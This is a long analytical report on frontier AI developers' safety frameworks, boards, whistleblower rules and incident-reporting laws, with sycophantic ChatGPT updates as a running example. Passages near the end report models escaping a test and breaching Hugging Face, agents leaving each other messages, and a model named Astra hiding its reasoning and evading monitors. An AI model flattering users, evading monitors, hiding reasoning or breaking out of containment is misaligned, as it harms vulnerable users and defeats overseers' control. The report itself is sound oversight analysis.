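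An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the tests and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and may decide without the group. A board committee can review his decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also match dangerous abilities to safeguards. Anthropic publishes reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and aims to have outsiders review them. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, an internal Google body must approve a written safety case before the company releases a model broadly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found the framework's section on governance thin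 and concluded that Google still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies in 2025. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. It also set a very loose limit on dishonesty, requiring Grok to lie less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie.

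### Harms that fall below the thresholds

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the first framework's, but it is still about disasters.

| Framework | Harm it is meant to prevent | Dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself |
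| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm from the most powerful models | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

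Even a product that killed thousands of its users might not meet these definitions. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 3%, about 2,200 more people would die each year, by the same arithmetic that gave 720 for a rise of 1%. But OpenAI tracks a danger only if tests can measure it and the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Nobody can yet measure a 3% change in suicide risk, and the deaths would come one at a time, while OpenAI could still change the model. The legal threshold of 50 deaths applies to a single incident, and each suicide would probably count as a separate one.

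The framework also doesn't cover most updates to existing models. OpenAI applies it to a new version only if that version could plausibly cross a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. HH, the April 2025 update, was more sycophantic but no better at making weapons, so OpenAI could release it without breaking any of the framework's rules.

OpenAI has a good reason for keeping its framework's list of risks short. It says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. A committee that had to consider every complaint about ChatGPT's tone might well miss a problem with a test for biological weapons risk. But because the scope is narrow, a company can't cite its safety framework as an answer to a bereaved family.

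### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, did cover persuasion, a danger close to sycophancy. It would have rated a model Critical if the model could write something "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the persuasion category on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out HH.

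OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions, such as labels on AI-made content. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) noted in its headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

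The old persuasion category would almost certainly not have stopped HH, bad as the timing looks. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024, and the old rules allowed it to release medium-risk models. The category also covered how well a model could change people's minds, whereas HH agreed with what users already believed. Still, it gave OpenAI's safety committee a reason to ask how ChatGPT affected its users' beliefs before each major release. OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being, but those studies can block a release only if someone makes the release depend on their results.

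Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it announced that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation to its framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The new threshold is for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that deepens one man's delusion is still well below that threshold, but Google now has to develop tests for manipulation, and these might also reveal milder versions of the problem.

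OpenAI brought manipulation back as a risk in the framework it wrote for regulators. The framework's examples are influence operations and election interference, so it is mostly concerned with the public's political opinions. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no levels of risk for manipulation, although it has three each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for a foreign government's campaign to influence an election, which no test could reproduce, but much less sense for sycophancy, which OpenAI can measure before release by giving a model a few thousand prompts.

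### Who handles everything else

Anthropic leaves harms short of catastrophe to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, and to its research on AI's effects on society. Google has separate launch reviews for models and for the products built on them, and Google (2026) reports that it monitors its consumer products after launch by collecting feedback and studying usage logs. OpenAI relies on the Model Spec, its usage policies and its product safety teams. In October 2026, the announcements on its *Safety* page included a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, both published separately from its frameworks.

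These arrangements may work well, but outsiders usually can't tell. The published frameworks give a rough idea of what result would stop a release, but no major developer has published a comparable threshold for sycophancy or bad advice about suicide. Product rules can also be bad. For example, Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and the document became public only because Reuters reported on it.

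OpenAI could easily write a public rule for these harms. It already tests its models on difficult conversations about mental health, and GPT-5 scored 27% before an update and 92% after it. If OpenAI had promised not to release any model that scored below 80%, it would have had to hold back the earlier version. It could reduce the risk of training its models just to pass the test by keeping the conversations secret and replacing them regularly.

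### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

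This reasoning is reasonable for the dangers in the framework. If ChatGPT refuses to help a terrorist, he will use the rival's model once it is available, so OpenAI's safeguards will then protect far fewer people. The reasoning would be much weaker for harm to customers. A lonely teenager doesn't search for the chatbot most likely to hurt him, and the safeguards on the one he uses protect him whatever other companies do.

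The clause could still lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own to 60% and remain the more careful of the two. A third company could then relax its safeguards by comparing itself with them. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition holds, and each reduction looks smaller as the world gets more dangerous. In its announcements about Astra, the first model it rated Critical, OpenAI justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not use this clause.

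Anthropic made a larger change. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, it could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it replaced this rule with a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It does promise to stay in line with some of these measures if it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too.

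Anthropic's reason is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. It wrote that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic is open about the incentives in its argument. A promise that everyone expects a company to break is worth little, and withdrawing it openly may be better than reinterpreting it under pressure. But a promise to hold back matters most when holding back would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its commitment for that situation. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as making its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the new risk reports may do that. The company also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress,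 though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company can do that, but the earlier policy was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Most of the changes were small, and some added oversight, but a policy that a company can rewrite so easily constrains it only as much as its managers want.

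### Do the companies keep their promises?

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a panel of experts' grades for eight companies' safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI got a D. These grades are a rough guide because the experts worked mainly from public information and companies' answers to a survey, so a company could improve its grade by explaining itself better.

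Researchers at Stanford University grade companies only on transparency. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, they give OpenAI a point for each specific question it answers adequately, such as which program it uses to collect web pages. Knowing the program's name helps publishers who want to keep their articles out of ChatGPT's training data, but the score doesn't show whether OpenAI withholds dangerous models.

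Companies have also been late with system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that they publish with their models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. xAI published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model that summer. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that it was not a frontier model, or one of the most advanced. A company may have run the tests before release, but until it publishes the card, users have to rely on its word during the weeks when the model is least understood.

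In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses, which included finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk. They do sound minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but a company that checks its own compliance can choose how thoroughly to do so.

California has turned some of these promises into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. According to a California State Assembly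 analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company makes in good faith if they were reasonable at the time.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for hacking. When OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale internally, its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not putting these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, which it said this one could not. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

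The text mostly supports the critics. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk, but doesn't make it a condition for requiring the safeguards. However, OpenAI can also meet the requirement by proving that a model can't act autonomously, so the important question is whether it had test results showing this before the release. The Midas Project doubts that it did, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". This remains an allegation, and OpenAI's internal test reports would be the best evidence for either side.

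The law may also encourage companies to promise less. It requires a company to follow its published framework, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. In May 2026 OpenAI named its Frontier Governance Framework as the one it uses to comply with SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has a separate document for SB 53. Both companies had an innocent reason for the separation, since the law defines catastrophic risk differently from their own policies. But it could make it harder to punish a company for breaking its more ambitious promises.

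OpenAI lobbied against California's AI law SB 53 in 2025 but in August 2026 asked the state to strengthen it, according to Fortune (2026). An expert told the magazine that a tougher law might help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to apply to models still in training.

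### Two expensive delays

In July 2026, OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the models it was preparing for release.

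Astra, a different model, has been the most serious test of OpenAI's framework so far. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was on hold and that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted the training run on 28 August.

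By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) described the safeguards that OpenAI believed made the model safe to release. In tests where people tried to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and told customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It released Astra broadly on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

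OpenAI followed its framework in important respects, but may not have done so in others. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still planning that update when the evidence about Astra came in. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI stopped only some of the work. It could argue that the stricter controls it specified the same day were good enough, but the 2025 framework gives no Critical standard to compare them with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI therefore released Astra knowing that one of its safeguards had a weakness, but it disclosed the weakness to the public.

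The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the report is right, OpenAI broke up the team just before it was most needed, though the company later assessed Astra and delayed it.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back from general release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, while its rivals kept releasing models. In June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

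Sceptics suspected that the announcement was marketing, since calling a product too powerful to sell is a very effective way to advertise it. That June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. So the danger was at least partly real, and Anthropic may also have benefited from the publicity.

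Anthropic's framework did not require managers to hold back the model, because none of its thresholds covers hacking. Executives can also hold back an update that staff find too flattering, and they would usually give up much less by doing so. OpenAI's delays weaken the excuse that competition rules out even a pause of a few weeks. In 2026 the company slowed its most important model because of hacking, but in 2025 it had kept the sycophantic GG as the default, partly because GG was better at maths and coding.

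### What a framework shows about intentions

A chief executive who approves a model under OpenAI's framework formally accepts the remaining risk. Someone has to make that decision for any product, so it isn't damning, and neither is admitting to foreseeing harm in general.

The companies' safety records could still be important evidence in court. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to its safety committee and the committee's reasoning. If the chief executive released a model against the committee's advice, those records would show that he had a specific warning and probably an available remedy. If he followed the advice, they would be good evidence that he took care over the dangers the committee considered. A company that keeps such records for hacking but not for sycophancy makes it harder to prove what its executives knew about harm to customers, whether or not it means to.

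Leaving sycophancy out of a framework is weak evidence of bad intentions, because the companies have an honest reason to focus on catastrophes. The omission becomes stronger evidence once executives know about the harm, as OpenAI's have since at least May 2025. They also know how to set a threshold, test models against it and delay a model that fails.

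## Who inside a company can stop an unsafe release?

A safety framework restrains a chief executive only if someone else in the company can refuse a release. At OpenAI, a committee of the board can halt a release and has formally asked for two delays. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Nobody at Meta or xAI can overrule the controlling owner for long. But people who have the power to refuse can use it only if they hear about the danger. In 2023, most of OpenAI's directors decided they couldn't rely on Sam Altman to tell them.

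### Who chooses the directors

OpenAI began as a non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the business. The business is a public benefit corporation, so it must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares after a restructuring in October 2025. Investors therefore can't install directors who would put sales before safety.

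Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they don't lose money on their own shares if Anthropic delays a model. Fortune reported that the seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The vote ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

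This arrangement protects Anthropic's managers from impatient shareholders, but it makes the trust almost the only outside check on them. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, and it is indirect. If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a dangerous model next week, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to stop him or elect new directors in time. As far as the public knows, the trustees have never tried to stop a release.

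Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and his special shares, with ten votes each, give him a majority of the votes. He could therefore remove directors who overruled him. Nick Clegg could warn colleagues about teenagers and sexualised chatbots, but he couldn't make Zuckerberg agree. CNBC reported that xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

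Control by one person can be good for safety, because an owner who can't be fired is free to give up revenue. Zuckerberg didn't have to worry about his job when Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. But he could just as easily have let teenagers keep using them. An owner with that much power also can't blame investors or the board for a decision to go ahead with a release.

### OpenAI's safety committee

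The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that directors of the business would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security.

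That last power matters to ordinary users because the committee could block a sycophantic model that OpenAI's safety framework would allow. The board gave the committee authority over safety in September 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the sycophantic update HH. There is no public sign that anyone asked the committee about HH, and OpenAI may have thought the update too small to need its approval.

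Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony appears in a review of OpenAI's compliance by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that thinks the company's restructuring was bad for the public. The testimony is some evidence against the view of Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant or what was wrong with them, so the delays may have had nothing to do with how ChatGPT treats its users.

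OpenAI also hasn't explained what it counts as "safety and security". A director has to ignore profit when judging ChatGPT's tone if they consider it a safety issue, but may weigh the revenue if they consider it a product issue. But the agreement with California includes a promise to keep reducing risks "to teens and others", which suggests the attorney general was thinking about harm to customers as well as catastrophes.

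The committee has practical weaknesses too. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. When the review came out, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the board of the business. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw little chance that the present board would dismiss Altman.

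Later in September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He will only observe meetings of the business's board, so he appears to be the second independent director the attorneys general had asked for. Christiano did some of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can teach a chatbot to flatter, so he should recognise that problem if someone brings it to him.

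Researchers can sometimes stop a release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released HH, a model update, because it did well in an A/B test, even though some staff thought it felt off. This suggests that OpenAI now gives researchers' doubts more weight, at least when the danger is that a model will exceed its instructions.

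### What Altman told the board

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to stop an unsafe release, but several of them had come to doubt what Altman told them about releases.

Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. But Helen Toner, who was also on the board, had already said publicly that the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

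That winter, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on users in India before the shared committee approved it, which TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists as another warning sign for the directors.

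The most direct evidence is Mira Murati's testimony, mentioned earlier, that Altman said OpenAI's lawyers had let a new model skip a safety review. According to AI Directory, she checked with Jason Kwon, who gave her a different account, and she had the model reviewed anyway. By her account, the review happened only because she didn't rely on what Altman told her. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer claimed OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review after Altman falsely said it didn't need one. If Murati and the lawyer were talking about the same model, they disagree about whether it was reviewed.

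David Schizer, an expert on charities whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming the lawyer's facts were right. His principle is sound, because directors who get false information about reviews can't tell whether a release that caused no harm was safe or just lucky.

Altman denies that he is dishonest. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He has also said that he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. AI Directory reports that in an April 2026 blog post he admitted mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the dispute with the board. This may explain part of Murati's complaint that he told different people opposite things, since people who avoid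 conflict often tell others what they want to hear. That explanation would not make his statements more reliable for directors, who have to vote on the basis of what he says.

### The dismissal and return of Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

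Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an earlier deposition, he said that much of the memo's material came from Murati and that he had relied on second-hand knowledge, so his memo and her testimony are not independent evidence.

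Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without him. Murati wanted him to stay despite her complaints, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return and testified that he did so to try to save the company from destruction.

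The board could legally remove Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. The directors gave the staff almost no examples of what Altman had done, and Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. They might have kept more support if they had described the disputed safety reviews, so a board may still be able to dismiss a popular chief executive.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new directors, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found that the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings count in Altman's favour, but the investigation produced no written report, according to a New Yorker article that Tech Brew summarises, so outsiders can't see how the firm dealt with each disputed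 statement.

### What the jury in Musk's case decided

Much of this testimony became public through Musk's lawsuit, which OpenAI won on 18 May 2026. The jury found only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict therefore doesn't show that the jury believed Altman. The jury was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

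A victory for Musk wouldn't have shown that OpenAI endangered its customers either. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves. *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the judge made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers, and that Musk said he would appeal. The witnesses' sworn statements are still evidence about how OpenAI's leaders treated their board, and plaintiffs in other cases can try to use them.

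### The promise of computing power

Someone also has to fund the research that finds a danger. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

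OpenAI could argue that it still had three years to deliver. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 5% a year or most of it in the fourth year. Spread evenly, it would have come to about 4% over the team's ten months, so the 1% or 2% reported by the New Yorker is a large shortfall if it uses the same baseline. By closing the team, OpenAI gave up the chance to catch up later.

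The refusals aren't straightforward evidence against Altman, because Kahn's sources named Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, as the executive who relayed them, and said that Murati took part in the decisions. More chips probably wouldn't have helped vulnerable users, but the team's experience is a warning about promises to customers. Even the intended recipients can't prove that they didn't get what a company promised if the company never defined it.

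### Staff who speak out

Employees often see a fault before any director does, but they can lose a lot by talking about it. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back their vested equity if they publicly criticised the company or mentioned that the clause existed. The company told them they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign.

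After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman posted that he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and would fix the paperwork. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers over its staff's equity. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove he knew. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could still have kept people quiet.

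In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect people who go public after other methods have failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate.

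Staff who can't change a decision can resign, as Leike did. That may alert the public, but it also removes someone who would have objected to the next release. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very advanced AI, left after the company dissolved her team in late 2024. She testified that OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without such work. TechCrunch reported that, under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's in her "speculative opinion". Workers who resign from one AI company on principle may not find a more careful one to join.

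### Whistleblower laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update their officers and directors on them every quarter.

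The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it sets the threshold for a catastrophe far above harm to individual users. An employee on OpenAI's Model Behavior team who warned that ChatGPT was endorsing delusions would probably not qualify. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of the law. She might argue that the company had broken consumer protection rules, but she would be taking a legal risk.

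A 2019 European Union directive protects workers who report breaches of product safety and consumer protection law, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. These rules are better suited to reporting harm to customers, but they mainly help people who work in Europe, and most staff at the leading developers are in the United States.

A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. It would protect employees who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from making staff sign this protection away.

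### When a warning doesn't reach the top

Warnings can get lost even if nobody suppresses them. General Motors' faulty ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and stopped the airbags from inflating. In 2014 Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor GM had hired to investigate, reported that engineers had known for about ten years that cars were stalling, but had treated this as an inconvenience because they didn't realise the fault also disabled the airbags. Other staff, who didn't know about the switch, studied crashes in which airbags had failed.

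In 2006, a GM engineer approved a better ignition switch without changing its part number, so investigators couldn't see why older cars failed and newer ones didn't. A Wisconsin police officer had connected the switch to the airbags' failure to deploy by 2007, but GM didn't recall the cars until February 2014. GM counted 13 deaths, but its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

Valukas found no evidence that Mary Barra, who became chief executive that January, knew about the safety defect until shortly before the recall. If he was right, she did not knowingly accept those deaths. Ignorance is a good defence to that charge unless the executive arranged to stay ignorant, for example by punishing bad news or telling staff to keep the word "defect" out of their reports. Courts often treat such wilful blindness much like knowledge.

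Other executives never discourage bad news but don't set up a way to receive it. The Delaware Supreme Court considered a board like that in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, whose managers had seen worrying test results. The directors had no food safety committee and didn't regularly discuss the subject, and the court allowed a shareholder to sue them for failing to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risk. OpenAI's business is also a Delaware corporation, and harm to ChatGPT's users is surely one of its most important risks. Such suits are hard to win, though, and any money normally goes to the company rather than the customers it hurt.

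In 2026, before its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had a failure much like GM's. According to Not For Private Gain, one team noticed in May that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but nobody understood what this meant. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack in July, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It isn't known whether the safety committee had heard about any of the earlier signs.

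Altman can't say he didn't know about the strange emails of March 2025, because he received them himself, but he may be able to say he didn't know about the testers' doubts over the HH update. Ignorance has been a much weaker excuse since OpenAI published its account of that update in May 2025. Any senior executive there who still doesn't get regular reports on how ChatGPT treats people with delusions could ask for them.

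## Who must be told when an AI product harms someone?

When a company has to report an injury to a regulator, the report is dated proof of what the company knew. Without such a duty, the proof stays in internal messages that outsiders see only if someone leaks them or sues. As of December 2026, neither California nor New York requires an AI developer to tell the state if a teenager kills himself after months of conversations with its chatbot. European Union rules probably do require a report, at least from the largest developers and for deaths in Europe.

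A reporting duty lets a regulator penalize a company for reporting a defect late, without having to prove that anyone there accepted the harm. American carmakers, for example, must tell the federal road safety regulator about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. General Motors missed that deadline for an ignition switch defect that killed people, and in 2014 it agreed to pay a $35 million penalty. The regulator had to prove only that GM had known about the defect and reported it too late.

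A reporting law can also reward companies for staying ignorant. If the deadline runs from the day a company concludes that its product is dangerous, the company can delay reporting by putting off that conclusion. A deadline that runs from the day the company hears of an injury is harder to avoid.

### The American laws

SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from AI, has applied since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

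- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person is hurt or killed.
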